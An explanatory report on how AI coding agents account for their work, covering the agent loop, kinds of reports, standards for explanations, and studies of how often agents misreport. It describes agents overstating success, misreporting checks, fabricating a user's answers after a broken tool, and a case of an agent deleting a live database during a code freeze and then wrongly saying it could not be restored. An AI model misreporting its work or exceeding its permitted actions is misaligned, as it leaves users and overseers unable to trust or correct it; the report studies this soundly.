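# How AI coding agents explain their work and cite evidence for it

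## What does a coding agent do, and what accounts of its work does it give?

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading and editing files and running commands until it finishes a programming task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. A user types a request, the agent works for seconds or hours, and the user gets back changed code and a short message about what happened. Developers can inspect the code, but they rarely follow each step that led to it, so the closing message may be all they read about those steps.

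### The loop

A coding agent consists of a model and the software around it, called the harness, which take turns. The model can only receive and produce text. The harness assembles the text that goes into the model, carries out the actions the model requests, and displays the session to the user. People use these terms loosely. For example, the developer Lynch (2026), in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, uses "agent" to mean only the harness, and compares it to a body with the model as the brain. This report uses "agent" to mean both together, since neither could fix a bug without the other.

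*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes the cycle. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt, together with instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as reading a file or running a command. The harness executes any tool call, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call.

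A tool call is only text that the model writes. In Bolin's sample, the model names a tool, "shell", and supplies the command `cat README.md`, which prints the contents of a file, along with the directory to run it in. The harness runs the command and stores the output under the same identifier as the request. That output comes from the computer, not the model. This matters whenever the agent later tells its user about the result, because the model can describe it in any words it likes without changing the stored output.

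The loop ends when the model produces no more tool calls, and nothing in the cycle as Bolin describes it checks that the task is done. Some harnesses add such a check. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists a verifier among the usual parts, which tests whether the agent accomplished the task instead of relying on the model's report.

A session's trajectory is the full record of its messages, tool calls and outputs, in order. Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, divide it into iterations, each with an optional "thought" in plain language followed by pairs of actions and results. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, collected 635,886 sessions from GitHub's cloud agent platform and found an average of 45.6 tool calls per session among those with a log. The average for the Claude Code sessions in *TraceDance*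 (2026) is 52.4. Few people would read about fifty tool calls and their outputs to check a routine fix.

Reading a trajectory takes some care because harnesses send automatic messages, such as reminders and scheduled prompts, under the same "user" label as the person's own messages. In the Claude Code sessions of *TraceDance*, people wrote about three quarters of the input with that label.

The model does not always have access to the whole trajectory. It can process only a limited amount of text at once, and when a session nears that limit, both Codex and Claude Code replace the conversation so far with a shorter version. Claude Code can also hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent with a separate conversation. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the main model then receives only a summary, without the subagent's tool calls. So at the end of a long session, the model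 may be describing its early steps from a summary and a subagent's steps from the subagent's report.

### The date test

Take an invented case. A project has 40 tests, and one of them, a test of date handling, fails. A user asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent reads three files: `dates.py`, the file that contains the failing test, and one file that calls the function `parse_date`. It edits `parse_date` in `dates.py` and runs 12 of the 40 tests, which pass. Then it closes with a message that makes four claims:

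- It changed `parse_date` to accept two-digit years.
- The missing format was the cause of the failure.
- All tests pass.
- No other behaviour changed.

The trajectory behind this message contains three file reads, an edit, and one test command with its output. The agent did not run the other 28 tests, but someone who reads only the message cannot know that. The diff would not show it either, because it lists only the lines that a change adds and removes.

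### Why the display depends on the harness

The user of the date-test agent might have watched each file open and each test result appear, or might have seen only the four claims. The model could have produced exactly the same text in both cases, with the harness showing more of it in the first.

Coding agents normally hide some of the record of their work from the user. *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build Claude Code's loop into their own applications, describes three options. The application can receive only the final result, the messages from every turn with the tools they called, or a live stream of the text as the model generates it. Anthropic's own products run the same loop in the terminal, the desktop app and Slack, but each interface displays it differently. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a text file on the user's machine,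 regardless of what the screen shows. Richards and colleagues note that GitHub's web interface shows an abridged session log.

The harness also filters what reaches the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, defines the harness as the layer that controls which observations reach the model, how actions run, and what persists afterwards. The harness therefore affects both what information the model has when it writes an account of its work and what the user gets to read.

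### The kinds of account

A coding agent can leave several accounts of one session. Most are generated text, which a model wrote and could have written differently. Others are mechanical records, which ordinary software produces by logging or computing something.

| Account | Who writes it | When | Generated or mechanical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The model | Before an answer or a tool call | Generated |
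| Reasoning summary | Presumably a second model | Once there is a trace to shorten | Generated, from generated text |
| Progress line | The model, or the harness | Beside each step | Either, often side by side |
| Plan | The model | Before the work, with updates during it | Generated |
| Work report | The model | Usually at the end of the loop | Generated |
| Commit message | The model | When it saves changes to the project's history | Generated |
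| Pull-request description | The model | When it submits the change for review, with later edits | Generated |
| Command output, diff | The computer | When a command runs or a file changes | Mechanical |

The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it answers or acts. *What is reasoning* shows that in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, whose files anyone can download, the trace is the same sort of text as the answer. A marker opens a separate channel for the trace, and a parser sends whatever follows the marker to its own stream. Anyone who runs gpt-oss can read that stream in full. For the models that OpenAI hosts itself, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* rules out access to the full trace "for the time being", and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* states that users get only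 a summary of the reasoning, for safety.

This is the only place where the harness does not have final control over what the user sees. In Bolin's sample from Codex, a readable reasoning summary arrives with a block of encrypted text. The harness returns that block to OpenAI's server at the next step, and the server can decrypt it. The user and the software on the user's machine can read only the summary. *What is reasoning* presumes that a simple model writes the summary, but this is less certain.

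Progress lines are short remarks that appear while the agent works. *Autonomous coding agents* (2025) reproduces the log of a Codex run in which the agent was asked to tidy up the labels on a dashboard. The line "I'll format the code using Prettier as instructed" appears beside a command that ran a code formatter. The article interprets such lines as summaries of longer reasoning, since they are far too short to be all of it. Copilot's session pages similarly label each action with a description such as "View repository", and readers can expand the entry to see the command and its result. Although the label and the command look like one item on the page, the agent ran only the command.

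A plan initially describes work that has not happened yet. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent explores the project and proposes a plan without editing the source files. In Codex, the plan is a separate tool call with fields for the steps and an explanation. According to Sohail and colleagues, Copilot writes a checklist in the body of the pull request at the outset and updates it as the work proceeds, and GitHub keeps the earlier versions. Once the agent starts to mark items as done, the plan becomes a running report. The harness then has a record that the model marked the item, but this is not a record of the work itself.

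The work report is the agent's own account of what it did and what it established. It is usually the closing message, though an agent can also give one partway through a long conversation. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) treats a report as the complete account at one point in a conversation and a claim as any checkable statement within it, so the date-test message is one report with four claims. Text written by the model can also appear alongside data recorded by software. In Anthropic's toolkit, the last item of a session holds the model's final text, such as the sentence about the tests, together with the cost and software's count of the tokens used (the small units of text in which models read and write).

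A commit is a saved set of changes in a project's history, and its message stays with the code after the conversation is gone. The version-control program records the date and the changes, while the agent writes the message as part of the command that makes the commit. Many agents also add a line that credits them as co-author. In Claude Code, the model writes this line because the harness inserts an instruction into the conversation, although the line looks as if a program added it automatically. Users can remove the line. *Agentic Much?* (2026), which searches GitHub for signs of coding agents in commit messages, branch names and configuration files, cautions that settings can turn all of these traces off.

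A pull request proposes a change to a shared repository for others to review. The agent writes the description that reviewers see at the top, and software computes the diff below it. According to Richards and colleagues, a pull request leaves out which files the agent read before it edited, which commands it ran, whether it ran the tests, and what it did if they failed. For the date test, a reviewer on GitHub would see the edited function and perhaps the sentence "all tests pass", while the count of 12 would be in the log.

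### Why the report matters more when people watch less

When a person approves every command, the work report adds little because they were present for the work. Several measurements suggest that this way of working is becoming less common. Most of these measurements come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the agents and used usage data from their own products.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code works before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users were still paying attention. They interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared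 with 5% for newcomers, but they were watching for trouble instead of inspecting each step. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. In recent versions, terminal sessions start in a mode where an automatic classifier does most of that review, blocking risky actions and allowing the rest without asking the user.

Users are also giving agents longer tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May 2026 about 70% of individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour, and about a quarter had made one that would take more than eight hours. A language model produced these estimates from the transcripts, and OpenAI calls them directional. People can't closely follow the commands of three agents at once, yet more than 10% of users run at least that many at some point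 each week, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind these figures.

Users mostly give up knowledge of how the agent did the work. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and only 20% of those on how to do it. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The user of the date-test agent decided that the test should pass, while the agent picked the function to edit and the 12 tests to run. The user learns of those choices only from an account of the work.

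People can lose track of the plan too. Lynch used to review plans before letting an agent start, but found them so badly written that he often skipped reading them. Sohail and colleagues examined 7,581 Copilot pull requests and found that 58% drew no comment asking the agent for anything further after it finished, and most of those were merged. The study didn't measure whether reviewers read the diffs, so some may have read every line.

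The next reader may also be another agent. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent resuming work from an earlier session with an empty context depends on records of what came before. Suppose a second agent picks up the date project a week later and finds "all tests pass" in the commit message. Such reports are often wrong, and this one covers only 12 of the 40 tests. If one of the other 28 now fails, the commit message gives the second agent a reason to look for the fault in its own changes.

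## What should an explanation of an agent's work achieve?

A user who receives a work report must decide whether to accept the change, reject it, inspect it further, or send the agent back with new instructions. An explanation is good to the extent that it helps the user make this decision correctly.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than the developer requested (51%). Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. And 41% often had agents claim to be finished when parts were missing or broken. An explanation should therefore tell the user how the agent understood the task, what it did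 beyond the request, and how much of the claimed result it confirmed.

### Seven standards and their tests

| Standard | Test |
|---|---|
| Support | Does the trajectory bear out every claim in the scope, conditions and state that the agent asserts? |
| Faithful rationales | Would the agent have acted differently without the reason it gives? |
| Unrequested choices | Does the report name the decisions that the request left open and that affect the result? |
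| Failures and gaps | Does the report list the checks that failed and the relevant checks that the agent did not run? |
| Citations | Can a reader follow the pointer from a claim and find the evidence for it there? |
| Readability | After one reading, can the user tell what changed, what is uncertain and what to decide? |
| Timing | Does the user learn of an irreversible step before the agent takes it? |

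The test for support follows Yang and colleagues, who accepted a claim only when the session's records supported its scope, conditions and state. "All tests pass" is too broad in scope because the agent ran only 12 of the 40 tests. One of their cases shows a problem with conditions. An agent rebuilt a plugin, tested its start-up with a mock client, a stand-in for the real service, and told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it. State means the version of the code. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but it had never run the version it delivered.

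A claim can be accepted even if the agent never checked it directly. In another session from Yang and colleagues, an agent claimed that `npm install` had generated `package-lock.json`. The agent never looked for the file afterwards, but the annotators accepted the claim because the file was absent beforehand, the command succeeded, and it normally creates that file. *AgentSWE* defines failure more narrowly, counting a report as unsupported only when the records contradict it. Under that rule, "No other behaviour changed" might not count as unsupported, because nothing in the date-test trajectory contradicts it. Error rates from studies with different rules are therefore hard to compare.

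The date test also contains a choice that the user never made. A function that accepts two-digit years must interpret "68" as either 1968 or 2068. Suppose the agent's edit interprets 00 to 68 as 2000 to 2068, and 69 to 99 as 1969 to 1999. That is harmless for delivery dates, but it would give someone born in 1950 a birth date in 2050. The rule is in the diff, but a reader may not notice it. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a programming assistant that does more than disclose such decisions. It asks the programmer for them as the work proceeds, and an editable record links them to the code.

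Explanations need a separate standard for reporting failures and gaps because agents' checks miss a lot. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work through a command line. They checked their finished solutions 99.5% of the time on average, and when a check indicated an error, it was right about 93% of the time. But many wrong solutions also passed, so passing a check is much weaker evidence that a solution is right than failing one is that it is wrong. Reports that admit problems seem to be more accurate. All nine unsupported reports in *AgentSWE* claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. But these numbers are small, and modest claims are easier to get right.

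An agent should explain a risky action, such as deleting a database, before taking it, while the developer can still stop it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. But a warning helps only if the developer reads it, and even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents preview which files or resources an action will affect, but leave it to future studies to test whether this improves approvals.

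### Scoring the date-test report

Assume that the test which originally failed is among the 12 that the agent ran.

| Claim | Evidence in the trajectory | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It changed `parse_date` to accept two-digit years | The edit to `dates.py` | Supported |
| The missing format was the cause of the failure | The agent read the code, and the test passed after the edit | Cause not isolated |
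| All tests pass | 12 of 40 tests ran and passed | Exceeds the evidence |
| No other behaviour changed | The agent read one file that calls the function | No evidence |

The share of supported claims is 1 of 4, or 25%.

The verdict on the cause is the most debatable. The agent read the function and the test, so a lenient scorer might accept an inference from the code, which would make the score 2 of 4. But the agent ran tests only once, after the edit, so it never saw the original error. Its edit might have fixed the test for another reason, such as by also changing how the function handles separators. To isolate the cause, the agent could have run the failing test, added only the new format, and run the test again.

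A version that passes could read:

> I changed `parse_date` in `dates.py` to accept two-digit years. It reads 00–68 as 2000–2068 and 69–99 as 1969–1999. You didn't specify a cutoff, so could you check this one? The test that failed now passes, as do 11 others (`pytest tests/test_dates.py`: 12 passed). I did not run the remaining 28 tests. The missing format probably caused the failure, but I did not run the test before my edit to confirm this. I read one file that calls `parse_date` and did not look for others. Any code that relies on `parse_date` to reject two-digit years will now behave differently.

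The user now knows to check the cutoff and run the other 28 tests. It would be even better for the agent to run those tests itself. If they passed, it could truthfully replace the disclosure with the shorter "all 40 tests pass".

The share of supported claims is a crude score because every claim counts equally. If the agent had added four true statements about files it read and commands it ran, the original report's score would have risen from 1 of 4 to 5 of 8 without the report becoming more useful. An agent could also avoid unsupported claims by making very few claims. Yang and colleagues therefore propose evaluations that compare three reports on the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one that hedges too much. In their example, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places, but one of them, a chart button, had received only the supporting import. The correction should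 flag the button and keep the claim for the places that did get a tooltip, because withdrawing the whole claim would hide the work the agent had completed.

### Support and faithfulness come apart

The scoring above doesn't test whether the agent's stated reasons were its real ones. Suppose the agent adds that it edited `parse_date` because the failing test uses a two-digit year. The test does use one, and the edit handles it, so a reader who checks the files finds nothing wrong. Now suppose that `dates.py` also contains an old comment with a request to support two-digit years, and that the agent would have made the same edit whatever the test contained. Then the agent made the edit because of the comment, and the reason it gave is only plausible, even though the facts in it are supported. A reader can't tell from the trajectory which reason was the real one, because the agent read both files.

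Conversely, an agent can faithfully report its reason for a change even when that reason is unsupported. In one of the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent was working on an application that played no sound. It reported that a browser function produces a stream that "doesn't carry audio data". A delegated assessment had raised this only as a possibility, and nothing in the session identified that function as the cause. If the agent rewrote the playback code because it took the suggestion for a fact, its rationale was faithful but its claim was unsupported.

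A reader can check whether a claim is supported by comparing it with the record of what the agent did. Checking whether an explanation is faithful usually requires changing the supposed reason to see whether the action changes too, as experiments on reasoning traces try to do.

### How deep can an explanation go?

*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Meta's FAIR laboratory, lists six capabilities that an agent should offer its users. One is transparency, which means that the agent should expose its inputs, reasoning, plans and past actions "at a depth suitable to inform oversight". The framework distinguishes three tiers, and an agent must satisfy the lower tiers before it can claim a higher one.

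- **Algorithmic:** The agent shows how information flows through it by design, including its own code and the standing instructions to its models. A coding agent might display the algorithms and libraries it uses to analyse code.
- **Verbalised:** The agent puts the rationale for its actions into words or code that the user can understand, for example by explaining why it suggests a certain refactoring.
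- **Mechanistic:** The explanation comes from inspecting the model's internals. For a coding agent, it would show how the model identifies patterns and anomalies in the codebase.

The tiers rank explanations by where they come from, not by how accurate they are. A faithful chain of thought is an example of the verbalised tier, but the framework includes no test for telling one from a fluent invention. Even a top-tier explanation would not add support for the agent's claims. A complete account of the computation that led the model to write "all tests pass" would not show whether the other 28 tests pass. D'Oro and colleagues place such checks under another capability, evaluation, which includes detecting whether a new feature passes its unit tests.

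### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

By the test in the first table, a stated reason is faithful if the agent would have acted differently without it. This is only one possible definition. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Its results are for prediction models and for explanations that select or weight parts of the input, so they apply to an agent's prose only by analogy.

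Two of the criteria are simple enough to work through, and both start from the model's score for its decision on the full input.

- **Sufficiency** is that score minus the score when only the parts named in the explanation remain. A low value is good, because it means that those parts were enough.
- **Comprehensiveness** is that score minus the score after someone deletes the named parts. A high value is good, because it means that the decision depended on them.

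Suppose the date-test agent has a 0.9 probability of editing `parse_date` when it has its full context. The failing test and the old comment contain the same information, so either can replace the other. The user's request further increases the probability of the edit. One explanation cites the test, and another cites the request.

| Explanation names | Score with only this | Score without this | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
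|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failing test | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| The user's request | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

By sufficiency, the test is the more faithful explanation. By comprehensiveness, it is the request. Neither calculation contains an error.

Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices within each criterion: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in favour of the explanation, and how to combine the results into one number. They express eight published criteria in terms of these choices. All eight require an explanation to match the model's behaviour, but they differ on what the explanation claims. "The test mattered" could mean that the test was enough to produce the edit, or that the edit wouldn't have been made without it. The general idea of faithfulness doesn't determine which meaning to use, so they reject the search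 for a single correct measure. An evaluator has to justify a choice based on the explanation's form, what it explains, the rules on what it must disclose, and its purpose.

Shanklin and colleagues work through a case from American credit law, which requires a lender that refuses a loan to state its "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in risk score among the factors. A reference close to the approval threshold suits this setting, because the applicant wants to know why they fell short of it. Joint effects are harder to divide. Suppose a short credit history and high use of credit add 4 to the risk score only in combination, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room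 for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two would have lowered the score by 4. If the figure for credit use was a mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues count this against the method, but they don't think it settles which rule should replace it.

Users of coding agents often want a reason so that they can change what the agent does next, which favours explaining an action by what it depended on. But if a failing test and an old comment would each have been enough to prompt an edit, removing only one would not have prevented it, so neither would count as an explanation by this criterion.

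### Where the standards conflict

The rewritten date-test report is about four times as long as the original, though it covers a change to only one function. A similar report on a session with fifty tool calls could contain pages of true statements about unrun checks and minor choices, and the reader might miss the one that matters. Yang and colleagues suggest that reviewers concentrate on claims that determine what they accept, merge, deploy or build upon. An agent can use the same rule to decide what to write. The cutoff for two-digit years belongs near the top because it could change the user's decision, while the names of the three files the agent read can stay in the log.

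An agent that stops to ask a question interrupts the developer, but one that continues on a wrong assumption creates work to fix later. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were also somewhat more likely to say that they approved code they didn't fully understand. The correlation is weak and doesn't establish causation, but it is a reason to save interruptions for steps that are hard to undo.

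Faithfulness can also conflict with readability. An edit may result from a messy mix of cues in the request, the code and the model's training. A simple one-sentence explanation is easier to read than a full account of those cues, but it may be less accurate.

### Is the diff enough?

One can argue for asking much less of agents, since code does the same thing whatever reason its author had for writing it. Reviewers can read the diff, run the tests, and accept or reject the change without knowing how the agent arrived at it. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) holds that an agent's self-report can mark an attempt as ready for verification, but only independently observed evidence can establish that the work is complete. Developers' priorities partly fit this view. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, 66% of responses mentioned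 reliability, and 35% mentioned seeing what the agent does and why.

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, goes further and proposes that independent agents review most changes instead of people. People would still approve high-risk changes, novel architecture, and code for which a named person is legally accountable. The paper argues from existing evidence and presents no new experiment. Monperrus also argues that people are poorly placed to catch subtle errors in generated code by reading a diff, which undermines the idea that a diff is enough for a human reader. In the survey, 51% of developers found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

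A larger problem is that the diff doesn't show the options the agent rejected, the 28 tests it never ran, or its effects outside the repository. For example, an agent can delete data with a command, or expose a password by reading a file, without changing the code. Only 20% of the surveyed developers logged or audited agents' actions. Running all 40 tests would provide the missing test results with little effort, but it wouldn't recover deleted data.

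Even a test result needs an explanation. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which draws on a questionnaire about reviewing AI-written pull requests, a reviewer who gets a result without one may have to work out which assumptions the agent made, whether the test exercises the risky path, and whether it ran in a representative environment. When reviewers know the human author, they can often answer these questions from shared context and conversation.

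There is a stronger case for not requiring rationales to be faithful, that is, to give the agent's real reasons. If the edit to `parse_date` is right, the user can merge it whether the test or the old comment prompted it. The real reason matters when the user wants to correct the agent or rely on it for the next task. A user who thinks the agent followed the test won't think to delete an outdated comment that could mislead it again.

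## How often do coding agents misreport their work?

Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from real sessions against the record and found at least one unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). Other researchers found rates below 2%, mostly because they counted only severe cases or looked only at pull-request descriptions.

### Where the sessions come from

Much of the evidence comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while doing their own work. The sessions come from public GitHub repositories whose developers use Entire, an open-source tool that saves each session's trajectory and links it to the resulting commits. Researchers can therefore compare what the agent told the user with what it did. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories.

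These sessions don't represent all work with coding agents. The developers are early adopters who agreed to publish their logs, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. None of the sessions involve private company code, and Claude Code accounts for 68.8% of them, down from 85% in the first release in April. Some of the worst sessions are probably missing, because if a developer throws away everything the agent produced, the log never reaches the public repository.

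### The 435 reports

Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions and took one report from each session that had one. They excluded messages that were not work reports or that they could not classify, which left 435 reports. One author checked the claims against the earlier conversation and tool records, and a second verified the labels. They counted a claim as an error if the records contradicted it or did not support its scope, conditions or state, but not merely because a test was missing. When evidence was missing, they left the claim unresolved and did not count it as an error, so the true error rate may be higher.

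They call these claims "unfaithful", but their test is one of support.

Most of the 162 affected reports had more than one unsupported claim; 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. The error rate is lower per claim than per report. Yang and colleagues also built an automatic detector, and its precision and recall on 2,356 claims from these reports imply that about 480 of the claims, or one in five, were unsupported.

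With 435 reports, chance alone could move the 37% by four or five percentage points in either direction. The paper presents the figure as a description of its sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat, partly because it used only one report per session, so a report from a session with many reports was less likely to be chosen.

### What agents get wrong

Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims to find out what kinds of errors agents make. A user had challenged each claim, and the agent had then conceded that it was wrong or unsupported.

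| Category | Claims | Share | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent claims more completeness or working behaviour than it achieved | It raised a default search limit from 100 to 20,000 and promised the user all findings, but the interface still asked for 100 |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | The agent misstates a number, an action or the result of a check | It reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
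| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The agent presents an unproven cause as fact, or states a wrong rule about a tool | It said that a tool prints no completion message in a trial run, and the user produced a trial run with that message |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent credits real work or a real result to the wrong source, object or version | It said that a fix was already on a pull request, which had merged over an hour before the fix existed |

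The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. In 110 of the claims that overstated success, the agent said something was complete when a required part was missing. In 71, it promised behaviour under a condition the code did not handle. In 56, it treated an intermediate step as proof that a feature worked.

One of those intermediate steps was a database fix. A user had reported errors about missing tables. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create the tables by running chunks of SQL, the language for database commands, and told the user that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program need them. The user restarted the server, got the same errors and objected. The agent then examined the routine again and found that it discarded any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk did, so none of the SQL ran. The agent had made the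 edit it described, and a reader of the diff would have found the new calls where the agent said they were. To catch the error, the agent would have had to start the server and look for the tables.

Another agent was working on a pull request from an outside contributor. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which passed, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But the pull request followed a branch in the contributor's fork (a separate copy of the repository), and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository. The tests checked only the code, so they could not detect this mistake. The user noticed it only because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent's first attempt at a correction also failed because it changed the branch's name but still pushed to the main repository.

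A third agent pushed a fix and reported that production, the live version of the service, was "deployed and healthy". The record included a healthy result, but it was for an older commit. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not started. Comparing the commit in the health result with the one containing the fix would have exposed the mistake.

In these sessions the edit, the passing tests and the health result were real, but they did not support the claims the agents based on them. Asking agents to list the commands they ran would therefore have helped only readers who noticed that the commands did not establish those claims.

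The two authors who sorted the claims agreed fairly well (0.757, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the table includes only claims where a user noticed a problem. Users can easily notice that a feature still fails when they try it, but they may never challenge a wrong explanation of why a bug occurred. Overstated success could therefore make up a smaller share of all unsupported claims than of those in the table.

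### What a wrong report costs

Yang and colleagues traced what happened after the user's challenge in 286 cases. Dealing with the problem took a median of three further user turns and 5.57 minutes of recorded time. The averages were higher, at 4.29 turns and 12.71 minutes, and one case in ten took more than 32 minutes.

The minutes cover the agent's responses and commands, including some waiting, but not the gaps before the user's next message, when the user may have been reading or testing. They also include work the agent should have done in the first place, such as the push to the contributor's fork. With an honest report, the user would not have had to discover that this work was missing, but the agent would still have had to do it.

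Correcting the sentence isn't always enough, because agents copy their claims into files. The agent with the wrong to-do count had also written that number into the project's status file. After the user asked how 6 items had become 14, the agent recounted, corrected the file and submitted the fix in a pull request.

Users were also unhappier in these exchanges. A language model, whose labels the authors reviewed, labelled 40.28% of their messages as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of messages from other SWE-chat sessions. The figure was still 30.71% without the first challenges. However, the two sets of sessions were not matched for difficulty, and broken software can frustrate users even when the agent describes it correctly.

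False reports matter most when the user has to act on them quickly. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a browser-based programming platform. By his public account, the agent deleted the application's live database during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing, and then told him he could not restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he would have given up data he could still recover. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion. One user's account doesn't show how common such failures are.

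### Errors that developers objected to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for developers' complaints instead of checking agents' reports. They combined 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 that developers had exported using SpecStory, another logging tool, for a total of 20,574. A language model read each session and extracted episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass discarded almost half of the episodes because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118. Two people reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

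The agent misreported its own work in 22.58% of the episodes. Only violating an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. An episode could have several labels. In one episode, a developer asked an agent to confirm, item by item, that a task was finished and that the feature worked. The agent replied that 10 of 10 items were in place. The developer's next message was an error report, because the database lacked a column that the feature needed.

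The 22.58% is a share of episodes, not of sessions or reports, and amounts to about 3,640 episodes. Even if each came from a different session, no more than 18% of sessions would contain one. That is well below the 37% of reports that Yang and colleagues found. A lower figure is expected, because this count includes a misreport only if the developer notices it and says so. It misses cases where the developer fixes the code without comment.

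The studies also overlap. Yang and colleagues started from the misreporting episodes in Tang and colleagues' study to collect their 339 conceded claims, so the two studies cannot independently confirm each other. The 435 reports were a separate sample.

From February 2025 to April 2026, the share of problem episodes that involved inaccurate self-reporting rose, but problems of all kinds became rarer per user turn, so misreporting may not have become more frequent. For example, if problems fell from 100 to 60 per thousand turns while the share involving misreporting rose from 20% to 25%, misreports would fall from 20 to 15 per thousand turns.

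The rise is also uncertain. It is statistically significant across all sessions, but not within code editor sessions or command-line sessions alone. Misreporting makes up a larger share of episodes on the command line (26.66%) than in editors (20.36%), and command-line sessions are concentrated in the later months. Some of the overall rise may therefore come from people moving to the command line.

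### Severe cases

The AI research organisation Transluce used a much stricter test in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). It defined "overselling" as messages that would lead a reasonable user to think the work was materially better, more complete or better verified than the evidence showed, when accurate information was available to the agent. A language model judged 8,600 transcripts from SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work, and a second model argued against every severe verdict before deciding whether to uphold it. Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions.

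A case was severe if the consequences were serious, such as untested code going live under a false assurance, or if the behaviour was flagrant. One agent was supposed to interview its user about a project and record the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty reply sixteen times. Each time, the agent attributed a specific choice to the user in its reasoning. It then saved a file of these invented choices to the project's history. The user, who had seen no questions, asked where the answers had come from.

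Another agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working", although it could not get past the login to the page. Transluce counts this as overselling, but not as severe, because the user could quickly check the link. Saying "All tests pass" after running only 12 of 40 tests would probably also count as non-severe overselling. It could become severe if the agent relied on that claim to deploy the change straight to production.

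Transluce found omissions harder to catch than false statements, because a judge has to search the whole transcript to confirm that the agent left something out.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

A pull-request description can be checked against the diff without any session log, which allows much larger samples. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents and flagged 406 of them (1.7%) as highly inconsistent. They calculated a similarity score from three parts:

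score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × files + 0.3 × task

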